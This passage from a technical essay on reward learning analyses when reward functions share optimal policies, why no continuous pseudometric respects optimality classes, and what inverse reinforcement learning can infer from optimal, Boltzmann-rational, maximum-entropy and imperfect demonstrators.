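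These policies depend on τ. If a keeps the agent where it is and b moves it to the other state, the agent should take b in state 1 and a in state 2. If the effects of a and b are swapped, so are the optimal actions. Skalse's exception therefore doesn't apply. But under all dynamics, the two rewards rank policies differently. Always taking c has a return of −200 under the first reward and −400 under the second, while always taking d has a return of −400 under the first and −200 under the second. The conjecture is therefore false as stated.

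The reader suggested excluding policies that can never be optimal. That deals with c and d, but a corrected version of Skalse's example about non-positive rewards is still a counterexample. It has two states and two actions. The reward for action a is always 0, and the reward for action b is 0 if it leads to state 1. If b leads to state 2, the first reward function gives −1 whichever state b is taken in, while the second gives −5 if b is taken in state 1 and −1 if it is taken in state 2.

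By the argument above, a is always optimal, and b is optimal in a state exactly when taking it there never leads to state 2. This is true for both rewards, so they have the same optimal policies under every τ. When b always leads to state 1, every policy is optimal, so the reader's suggestion excludes nothing. The optimal policies also depend on τ. But the two rewards can rank policies differently. Suppose that a keeps the agent where it is, b always leads to state 2, and runs start in either state with probability 1/2. The policy that takes b only in state 1 has a return of −1/2 under the first reward and −5/2 under the second, while the policy that takes b only in state 2 has a return of −1 under both.

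In this example, b can be as good as a but never better. Even a small chance of landing in state 2 makes b suboptimal, however small the penalty is, so there is no threshold from which to infer the penalty's size.

A repaired conjecture would have to exclude actions like c and d, which are never optimal, and actions like b in the second example, which are optimal only in a tie. One way is to consider only rewards under which each action, in each state, is the *only* optimal action for some transition function. With two or more actions, the optimal policies must then depend on τ, so Skalse's exception is unnecessary. This would be a considerable restriction, because under many practical rewards some action is never worth taking. There seems to be no published proof or refutation of such a conjecture, nor any later answer to Skalse's questions about exact conditions and about P.

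## Why there is no continuous distance that respects only optimal policies

An algorithm that learns a reward from data will almost never recover the true reward or one exactly equivalent to it, so anyone evaluating the algorithm wants to know how far off the learned reward is. With an equivalence relation, they can only check whether the two rewards are equivalent. In a fixed MDP, there is a good way to measure how far two rewards are from ranking all policies alike, but no measure of the same kind can exist for how far they are from having the same optimal policies.

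### What a distance should do

*STARC* reviews the obvious ways to compare a learnt reward with the true one. Comparing them on test data may miss situations that an agent reaches when it optimises the learnt reward. Training an agent on the learnt reward and scoring it with the true one takes a lot of computation, and a bad score may result from the training rather than the learnt reward. The straight-line distance between the two rewards, treated as points, is easy to compute but misleading. Multiplying the stay-or-switch reward (0, 3, 0, −1) by 100 moves it by 313 without changing how it ranks policies. The rewards (0, 0.03, 0, −0.01) and (0, −0.03, 0, 0.01) are only 0.06 apart, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

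A useful distance has to ignore some differences, so it should be a *pseudometric*. This is a function d(R₁, R₂) that is never negative, is zero between a reward and itself, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality

d(R₁, R₃) ≤ d(R₁, R₂) + d(R₂, R₃).

Unlike a metric, a pseudometric can be zero for two different rewards, and rewards at distance zero count as equivalent.

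### How STARC metrics work

STARC stands for "standardised reward comparison", and it is a family of pseudometrics that share three steps:

1. Remove shaping and redistribution. A linear function sends each reward to a standard representative, which is the same for two rewards exactly when they differ only by these two transformations.
2. Normalise. Divide the representative by its length, which removes positive scaling. Trivial rewards have the representative zero, which stays at zero.
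3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One can choose the linear function, any norm as the definition of length, and any final distance that agrees with some norm up to constant factors.

In the stay-or-switch problem, the first step reduces a reward to (0, u, 0, v), and the next divides (u, v) by its Euclidean length. The reward (0, 3, 0, −1) becomes (3, −1) and then (0.95, −0.32), while (1, −1, −1, 8) becomes (−4, 11) and then (−0.34, 0.94). The distance between the results is 1.80. The maximum is 2, for a reward and its negative, so the two rewards are nearly opposite by this measure, although always switching is the only optimal policy under both. Raising the first reward's penalty for switching out of state 2 from 1 to 1.6 changes the optimal policy but moves that reward by only 0.17.

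### Soundness and completeness

*STARC* justifies these distances by what they imply about regret. A pseudometric is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

Suppose an agent moves from π₁ to π₂ because π₂ has at least as high a return under R₂. The left-hand side is the return the agent loses under R₁ by moving, and the bracket is the range of returns possible under R₁. If the distance is small, the agent can lose only a small part of that range.

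A pseudometric is *complete* if it satisfies the reverse bound and puts trivial rewards at distance zero from each other. The reverse bound requires a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some move of this kind lowers J₁ by at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂). The distance is therefore large only when such a move can lower J₁ by a large share of its range.

For the two rewards at distance 1.80, moving from "switch from 1, stay in 2" to "stay in 1, switch from 2" increases return under the second reward but reduces it under the first by 80% of the range. An agent that fully optimised the second reward would lose nothing under the first, but the definition also covers agents that stop before reaching an optimal policy.

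If d is both sound and complete, then d(R₁, R₂) = 0 exactly when R₁ and R₂ are ordering equivalent. Suppose the distance is zero. By soundness, whenever R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, so does R₁. Since d is symmetric, the same holds with the rewards exchanged, so the rankings agree. Conversely, if the rankings agree, switching to a policy that R₂ ranks at least as high never lowers the expected return under R₁, so the distance is zero by completeness.

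All STARC metrics are sound and complete. Any two pseudometrics with both properties agree up to constant factors, because the properties bound each one above and below by constant multiples of the same quantity, the worst-case regret as a share of the range. This leaves little room for improvement as long as regret is measured over all pairs of policies.

The experiments in *STARC* used a narrower definition of regret, which counts only optimal policies. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and four actions. A STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with this regret, or 0.873 when computed with a different norm. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier distance from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, and 0.782 for DARD, a variant that takes the transition function into account. So for random rewards, a distance built for rankings predicts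 the loss from full optimisation fairly well, though it can be badly wrong about a particular pair, as the value of 1.80 shows.

### Looking for a looser distance

Skalse calls this definition of regret quite strong and suggests that weaker guarantees might allow more permissive pseudometrics. However, no pseudometric can both be zero exactly when two rewards have the same optimal policies and grow gradually as the rewards come to disagree. The following argument derives this from the definitions and is not a published theorem.

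The trouble comes from ties. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, shows which parts of the problem are continuous. If no entry of the reward changes by more than ε, no optimal value Q*(s,a) changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). The optimal action set, however, can shrink abruptly. For any reward with a tie, Xu constructs another that differs from it by at most (1 + γ)ε in any entry and makes one of the tied actions the only optimal one in its state. (Xu uses this to explain why language models trained by reinforcement learning can change their behaviour sharply after a small change in reward.)

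So a reward with a tie lies on the shared boundary of several cones.

Now let d be a pseudometric that is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies. The argument needs two premises:

- d is continuous away from the trivial rewards. If rewards approach a non-trivial reward b, their distance from b shrinks to zero.
- At least two dimensions remain after factoring out shaping and redistribution, so |S|(|A| − 1) is at least 2.

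Take two neighbouring open cones and a non-trivial reward b on the wall between them. In the stay-or-switch problem, b could be (0, 3, 0, −1.5), with always switching optimal on one side and staying in state 2 optimal on the other. Let x be any reward in the first cone, and let x₁, x₂, x₃, … be rewards in the same cone that approach b. All of them are equivalent to x, so d(x, xₙ) = 0. The triangle inequality gives

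d(x, b) ≤ d(x, xₙ) + d(xₙ, b) = d(xₙ, b),

and the right-hand side shrinks to zero. Hence d(x, b) = 0. The same reasoning gives d(y, b) = 0 for any y in the second cone, and therefore d(x, y) ≤ d(x, b) + d(b, y) = 0. The distance can't tell the two cones apart.

On the map of the stay-or-switch problem, a path can go all the way round the origin, and the distance from its starting point stays zero at every ray it crosses. In general, a path of straight segments can join any two non-trivial rewards while avoiding the trivial ones, because removing a single point from a space of two or more dimensions leaves it connected. The classes are convex and finite in number, so the path changes class only finitely many times, and the argument above applies at each change. Every non-trivial reward is therefore at distance zero from every other, including its own negative.

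Ordering classes don't have this problem because no non-trivial reward lies on the boundary of two of them. On the map, they are separate rays from the origin.

Both premises are mild. Requiring continuity at the trivial rewards as well would rule out STARC metrics too, because repeatedly halving a reward brings it arbitrarily close to the zero reward, while a distance that ignores scaling stays the same. The second premise excludes only environments with a single action or with one state and two actions. With one state and two actions, the two open cones meet only at the trivial rewards, and a STARC metric already has the desired property because optimality and ordering equivalence coincide.

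### Giving up continuity

If we drop continuity, we can define the distance as 0 when two rewards have the same optimal policies and 1 otherwise. This is a pseudometric, but it doesn't measure how much two rewards differ. Rewards with penalties of 1.4999 and 1.5001 for switching from state 2 are at distance 1, and so are a reward and its negative.

The number of states in which the optimal action sets differ is also a pseudometric, and is a little more informative. But if x and x' are equivalent, then by the triangle inequality they must be at the same distance from every other reward. A pseudometric that respects the classes can therefore only assign one number to each pair of classes. In the stay-or-switch problem there are 36 such numbers, and none of them can depend on how large the gaps are.

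For the same reason, excluding rewards that are close to a tie doesn't help. The remaining parts of the cones no longer touch, so even the 0-or-1 distance is continuous on them, but it is still a table with one number for each pair of cones.

### Giving up the triangle inequality

A graded measure has to depend on how much return can be lost. If every state has positive start probability, one such measure is the sum of two losses, one for each reward. The loss for one reward is the most return that a policy optimal for the other reward can lose under the first, divided by the range of returns under the first. If a reward is trivial, its loss counts as zero.

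This measure is symmetric, and it is zero exactly when the optimal policies are the same. It is small for non-trivial rewards that are close together, even across a wall, because a policy that has only just become suboptimal loses very little. But it fails the triangle inequality, and four rewards in the one-state problem are a counterexample. Let ε be a small positive number.

| Pair of rewards | Loss under the first | Loss under the second | Sum |
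| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1−ε, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1−ε, 0) and (1−ε, 1, 0) | ε | ε | 2ε |
| (1−ε, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The first three steps lead from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and have a total length of 2ε, but the two ends are 2 apart. The two steps of length zero cause this mismatch because they change the size of the reward difference between actions 1 and 2 without changing which action is better.

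The usual way to restore the triangle inequality is to redefine the distance between two rewards as the length of the shortest chain between them. But since ε can be arbitrarily small, the rewards at the two ends of the chain are then at distance zero, as the general argument implies.

The example also rules out a counterpart of STARC for optimal policies. Suppose some pseudometric d were sound and complete in the looser sense that it agreed with this measure up to constant factors. The ends of the chain would then have to be at least some fixed distance apart, but the chain would also imply that their distance is at most a constant multiple of ε, which is impossible for small ε. Unlike the earlier argument, this one does not assume continuity.

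*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses a one-way version without the division by the range. Its loss is the most return that an optimal policy for one reward can lose under another. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this loss is not symmetric and violates the triangle inequality. Their counterexample to the triangle inequality halves a reward, which halves the losses under it. Dividing by the range would remove that counterexample, but the chain of near-ties would remain.

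The asymmetry of regret is useful information. An agent that optimises (1, 0, 0) loses only ε if the true reward is (1−ε, 1, 0), but it loses 1 if the two are swapped. Lazzati and Metelli also point out that the best reward to optimise may not be one of the candidates for the true reward. In a variant of their example, the true reward is either (1, 0, 0.9) or (0, 1, 0.9). An agent that optimises the wrong one loses 1, but an agent that optimises (0, 0, 1) takes action 3 and loses only 0.1 either way. Under a pseudometric, any compromise would be at least half as far from one of the candidates as the candidates are from each other. Someone who only needs a good policy is probably better off using the regret directly than trying to turn it into a distance.

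### Softening the policies

One could also replace optimal policies with entropy-regularised ones. Entropy regularisation gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly, and Xu proves that this makes the best policy change continuously with the reward. The distance between the regularised policies of two rewards is then a continuous pseudometric on rewards.

However, it doesn't respect the optimality classes. In the one-state problem with a bonus of standard size, each action's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. The agent takes action 2 about 11% of the time under (3, 1, 0) and 4% of the time under (3, 0, 1), even though only action 1 is optimal under both. The softened policy avoids the jump at a tie because it depends on the sizes of the gaps between rewards.

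### Comparing rewards from sparse data

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses a more practical problem with EPIC. Computing EPIC requires the reward for nearly every combination of state, action and next state, but real data often cover only a few. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 such combinations if any cell can lead to any other, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can experience fewer than 400 of them.

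Their distance, SRRD, first removes shaping from both rewards, using averages over transitions that are likely to appear in the data. It then takes the square root of half of one minus the correlation between the two resulting rewards. Positive scaling and constant shifts don't change this correlation. In a small demonstration with eight states, they standardised 1,000 rewards that differed only by shaping, so the result for a given transition should have been the same for all of them. With complete data, EPIC's result didn't vary. With about 77% of the transitions missing, it had a standard deviation of 7.36, and SRRD's varied less.

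Nyanhongo and colleagues say they aim to treat rewards with the same optimal policies as similar, but SRRD ignores only transformations that preserve the full ranking of policies. In the one-state problem, with all three actions weighted equally, the rewards (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have the same optimal policy but are about 0.33 apart on SRRD's scale from 0 to 1. SRRD doesn't match ordering equivalence exactly either. One of its terms is the raw reward of each transition, so S'-redistribution can change the distance.

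## What optimal behaviour reveals about a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Economists similarly infer people's preferences from what they buy. Researchers have used the method to study animals, and engineers use it for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify.

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a *behavioural model*, an assumed rule that turns a reward into a policy. The observer looks for rewards that the rule would turn into the observed policy. Usually many rewards fit, even with unlimited data and perfect knowledge of the environment. Skalse works out which rewards remain possible under the three rules used in most algorithms. The agent acts optimally under one rule and noisily under the other two.

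### Watching a perfect optimiser

Suppose the agent is optimal and takes every optimal action some of the time. The observer then learns the set of optimal actions in each state, which identifies the reward's optimality class but doesn't distinguish between rewards within it. Any reward in that class is sufficient for acting optimally in the same MDP. But Skalse proves that, unless there is only one state and two actions, the observer can't always tell how the true reward ranks the remaining policies.

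This ranking matters when the best policy isn't available. Watching an agent always switch in the stay-or-switch problem doesn't reveal whether its reward is (0, 3, 0, −1) or (1, −1, −1, 8). Suppose a new rule forbids switching from state 2, and runs start in either state with probability 1/2. Under the first reward, the agent should still switch from state 1, for a return of 3/2, because always staying earns 0. Under the second, it should stay in state 1, because always staying also earns 0 and switching lowers the return to −2.

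How much the observer can learn about the reward depends on the class. If at most one state-action pair is suboptimal, the class determines the whole ranking of policies. But if always switching is the only optimal policy, two rewards in the class can be almost 1.90 apart on the STARC scale used earlier, where a reward and its negative are 2 apart.

### What mistakes reveal

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more, provided that it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, the probability of each action is proportional to e raised to the power βQ*(s,a). The larger β is, the less noisy the agent. Dividing the probability of an optimal action a* by that of another action a gives

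π(a*|s) / π(a|s) = e^(β·δ(s,a)),

so an observer who knows β can calculate every gap from the action probabilities. Take the one-state problem with β = 1. Under (3, 1, 0) the agent takes action 1 about 7.4 times as often as action 2, and under (3, 2, 0) only about 2.7 times as often. A perfect optimiser would always take action 1 under both.

The gaps determine the expected reward up to shaping, because every expected reward is a shaping term minus its gaps. Skalse states the consequence as a theorem: a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. If the observer doesn't know β, the reward's scale is also undetermined, since doubling the reward and halving β leaves the policy unchanged. The observer still learns how the reward ranks all policies.

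As the noise vanishes, the evidence about the gaps becomes rarer:

| β | How often the agent takes action 2 under (3, 1, 0) | Under (3, 2, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 time in 9 | 1 time in 4 |
| 3 | 1 time in 400 | 1 time in 21 |
| 10 | 1 time in 485 million | 1 time in 22,000 |

For any finite β, the exact probabilities still determine every gap, but the observer needs more data to estimate the gaps as β grows. In the limit, the agent divides its choices equally among the optimal actions and never takes any other, so the observer can learn only the optimality class.

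The third rule is *maximum causal entropy*, another name for the entropy regularisation described earlier. A weight α sets the size of the agent's bonus for acting randomly. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational agent, this agent accounts for its own future randomness. Suppose the agent must choose between two doors and will stay behind the chosen one forever. Behind door A, one action gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0. Behind door B, both actions give 0.9. Door A is optimal, but with α = 1 and γ = 0.5 the agent picks door B 57% of the time, because acting randomly there doesn't reduce its reward.

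Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probabilities of such a policy as e^((Q − V)/α), where Q and V are the optimal values with the entropy bonus included. They work with a fixed number of steps, but the discounted case has the same form. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = α·log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(S')].

The last two terms together form a shaping term. Multiplying the logarithms of the action probabilities by α therefore gives a reward that differs from the true one only by shaping. This explains why Skalse finds the same ambiguity here, shaping and redistribution, as in the Boltzmann-rational model.

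With finite data, the observer can only estimate the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Quadrupling the number of demonstrations therefore halves the error. They measure an error in the weights only to the extent that it affects behaviour, so differences that no demonstration could reveal don't count.

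### When the observer assumes the wrong rule

Real people and animals don't follow any of these rules exactly. Skalse calls a behavioural model robust to a particular error if the demonstrator departs from the assumed rule for at least one reward, but the observer still always infers a reward in the right class. A departure is harmless in this way exactly when the demonstrator behaves as if it first applied some class-preserving map to its reward and then followed the assumed rule. Which errors are harmless therefore depends on the shape of the classes.

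An observer who assumes optimality can't tolerate any error in that assumption. A class-preserving map never changes which actions are optimal, so an optimal agent behaves the same way before and after the map. Every choice of a non-empty set of actions in each state is what an optimal agent would do under some reward. So if a demonstrator departs from the behaviour the observer assumes, the observer can't detect it and infers a reward from the wrong class.

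This standard is strict because a model fails it if the inference is wrong for even one reward. It also treats all wrong classes alike, even though the observer still infers a safe substitute for the true reward when the demonstrator only leaves out some optimal actions.

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be much more wrong about the demonstrator and still infer a reward in the right class. A class-preserving map can replace the positive gaps in value between optimal and other actions with any other positive numbers, and these gaps determine a Boltzmann-rational agent's action probabilities. The inferred reward is therefore always in the right class exactly when the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability and its most probable actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones.

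For example, suppose the rewards for three actions are (3, 1, 0) and the demonstrator takes them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers gaps from the best action of 0, 0.92 and 0.51, and so correctly identifies action 1 as the best but wrongly concludes that action 3 is better than action 2. Ties are easier to get wrong. If the rewards are (1, 1, 0) and the demonstrator takes the two optimal actions 46% and 44% of the time, the observer wrongly concludes that only the first is optimal.

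Someone who needs the ranking of all policies can tolerate far less error in the assumed model of behaviour. Skalse proves that the only harmless error is a wrong value of β, which may differ from one reward to another. Only scaling, shaping and redistribution preserve the ranking, and of these only scaling changes a Boltzmann-rational agent's behaviour, as changing β would. The same holds for the maximum-entropy rule and its weight α.

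Skalse gives no theorem for the maximum-entropy rule and optimal policies, because the condition seems hard to express as an intuitive property of the demonstrator. The two-door example shows the difficulty. The agent is most likely to choose door B, so an observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would misidentify the best door, while one who assumed the maximum-entropy rule would identify it correctly.

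The formula for r(s,a) gives a test. The observer infers the logarithms of the action probabilities, up to shaping and scaling, so the error is harmless exactly when those logarithms, used as a reward, have the same optimal policies as the true reward. In the example, they favour door A by 0.1, as the true reward does. But the result for one state may depend on the action probabilities in all later states, and applying the test requires solving an MDP.

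Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 acts almost at random under both the reward (0, 0.03, 0, −0.01) and its negative, so its two policies are nearly identical, although the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse shows that excluding tiny rewards doesn't solve this, because adding the same large shaping term to both rewards can make them arbitrarily large without changing either policy.

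### Using the reward in a different environment

People often infer a reward in one environment to use it in another. Skalse proves that none of the three rules can guarantee that the inferred reward has even the right optimal policies there. If the transition function changes at all, there are two rewards that explain the same behaviour in the old environment but have different optimal policies in the new one. The same is true if the discount changes, provided that in at least one state the agent's choice of action affects the next state.

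Optimal behaviour leaves redistribution and shaping undetermined, and these are harmless only under the transition function and discount used to calculate them. For redistribution, Skalse uses a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. One reward function gives 1 for each of these three moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, so going right has an expected reward of 1 under both. Both functions reverse the signs for leftward moves and give 0 for straight vertical ones, which makes them equivalent on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the agent always moves straight, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

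A three-state environment is enough to illustrate the role of the discount. From the start, the agent can go to the goal directly or through a middle state, and nothing more happens at the goal. The direct route gives a reward of 1. The detour gives 0 for the first step and 3 for the second, so with γ = 0.5 it has a discounted return of 1.5 and is the better choice.

Shaping with a potential of 10 in the middle state and 0 elsewhere adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the first step of the detour and subtracts 10 from the second, making the rewards 5 and −7. With γ = 0.5, the detour is still worth 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. With γ = 0.6, it is worth 5 − 4.2 = 0.8, so the agent should go directly to the goal. Under the original reward, the detour would be worth 1.8 with γ = 0.6, and the agent should still take it. An observer who watched the agent when γ was 0.5 can't tell which of these two rewards it has.

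A smaller change of discount needs a larger potential to reverse the choice. If γ rises only to 0.51, the potential must exceed 53. Because there is no limit on the size of a potential, Skalse proves that, whatever behaviour the observer saw, two of the rewards that explain it are as far apart in the new environment as a reward and its negative, or arbitrarily close to that. An observer with good reason to expect moderate rewards is in a better position than this worst case suggests.

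An observer can cause the same problem by assuming the wrong transition function or discount when inferring the reward. Skalse finds the result for the discount surprising, because researchers often choose discounts rather arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell which one an agent used.

### Averaging over the possible rewards

An agent that must act in a new environment still has to choose some reward. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli propose minimising the average loss over the rewards that explain the behaviour. They argue that picking an arbitrary one of these rewards is too optimistic and that preparing for the worst one may be too cautious. Because expected return is linear in the reward, minimising the average loss amounts to optimising the average reward, or *centroid*.

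The feasible reward set is an unbounded cone, so it has no average unless it is restricted to a bounded region. A common choice is to keep only rewards with all entries between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this restriction can favour some policies over others, because one policy may be optimal for a larger share of the remaining rewards than another.

They instead limit the sizes of the optimal values and gaps. In the earlier construction of equivalent rewards, this means averaging evenly over Ψ and δ instead of over the rewards themselves. They also adjust the limit on Ψ for each policy, so that every deterministic policy is optimal for the same volume of rewards. These volumes may no longer be equal in a new environment.

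For an optimal expert with a deterministic policy, the rescaled centroid gives 1 to the expert's action and 0 to every other action in each state the expert visits. In unvisited states, it gives every action the same reward, one divided by the number of actions. If the expert visits every state, the centroid is the earlier reward of 0 for optimal actions and −1 for all others, with 1 added throughout. Averaging over the class therefore preserves only the information about which actions are optimal.

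For a Boltzmann-rational expert who visits every state, the centroid is the negative of the list of gaps, up to scaling. For a maximum-entropy expert, it consists of the logarithms of the action probabilities. Whichever of the three rules the expert follows, a policy that is optimal for the centroid in the original environment is also optimal for the true reward, provided that the observer has assumed the same rule.

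The centroid for an optimal expert also takes little data to find. Suppose the expert visits 100 states and passes through each of them in at least a tenth of its runs. By the bound that Lazzati and Metelli prove, 77 runs are enough to recover the centroid exactly with probability 95%. (The runs must have at least as many steps as there are states.)

One example of the method uses a ten-by-ten grid, where the expert moves right for a few steps and then stops. In the new environment, each arrow action moves the agent in the opposite direction. An agent that optimises the centroid tries to repeat the expert's actions in the cells the expert visited. Its policy closely resembles one designed to match the expert's state and action frequencies as nearly as possible. This is reasonable if the expert cared about the actions themselves. But if the expert was pressing "right" to reach something on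 the right, the agent should now press "left", and the centroid contains no information about that.

### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

Even the optimality class may be hard to learn if nobody demonstrates optimal behaviour. Kim and colleagues try to recover it from several imperfect demonstrators, given an upper limit on how much return each one loses. They keep every reward under which no demonstrator loses more than its limit. Each demonstrator adds a linear constraint, so adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. It shrinks the set exactly when the new demonstrator would exceed its limit under some reward still in the set.

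Suppose the true reward in the one-state problem is (1, 0, 0), and a demonstrator takes action 1 three-quarters of the time and action 2 otherwise. It loses 1/4 per step compared with the optimal policy. Knowing that the demonstrator loses at most 1/4 rules out the reward (0, 1, 0), under which it would lose 3/4. It doesn't rule out (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), under which the demonstrator would lose only 0.075, even though action 2 is best under that reward. Under any reward that remains, always taking action 1 loses at most 1/3 per step.

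Kim and colleagues prove two general bounds on this worst-case loss of the true expert. Both assume that the stated limits are correct and so don't exclude any of the rewards one hopes to recover. The first bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the expert and has a small average limit. The second can be small even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, but this requires that every reward under which the expert would lose a lot also puts some demonstrator over its limit. That is more likely when different demonstrators are good at different parts of the task.

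If the worst-case loss is zero, the expert is optimal under every remaining reward. That isn't enough to recover the class, because the constant reward always remains. Under a reward from the relative interior of the expert's feasible set, the only optimal behaviours are those in the smallest face containing the expert's. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that maximises the gap between the demonstrators' average return and that of a poor baseline policy. This excludes the constant reward but doesn't guarantee one in the relative interior.

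The experiments tested the method on 20-by-20 grids with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. Each demonstrator provided 100 runs of 40 steps. In one set-up, each demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth knew them all and was optimal. In the other, each knew only one portal. The table gives the loss of the optimal policy under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps. The comparison method fits a single reward to all the data, assuming a maximum-entropy rule.

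| Demonstrators | Method | Loss with 1 demonstrator | Loss with 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

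The third row is the most impressive, because no demonstrator there knew more than one portal in 20. But a small loss shows only that the optimal policy is nearly optimal under the inferred reward. It doesn't show that worse policies score lower under that reward, since a constant reward would have zero loss.

A second experiment avoids this weakness. Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge answers to arithmetic problems that require up to five tools. Each demonstrator could use only one tool and made dummy calls in place of the others. The trained model compared correct answers with answers containing at most one wrong call. It preferred the correct answer 64% of the time after training on one demonstrator and 75% after training on all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% a constant reward would get.

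The method depends on knowing how imperfect each demonstrator is. When this is unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while monitoring performance. But a limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward.
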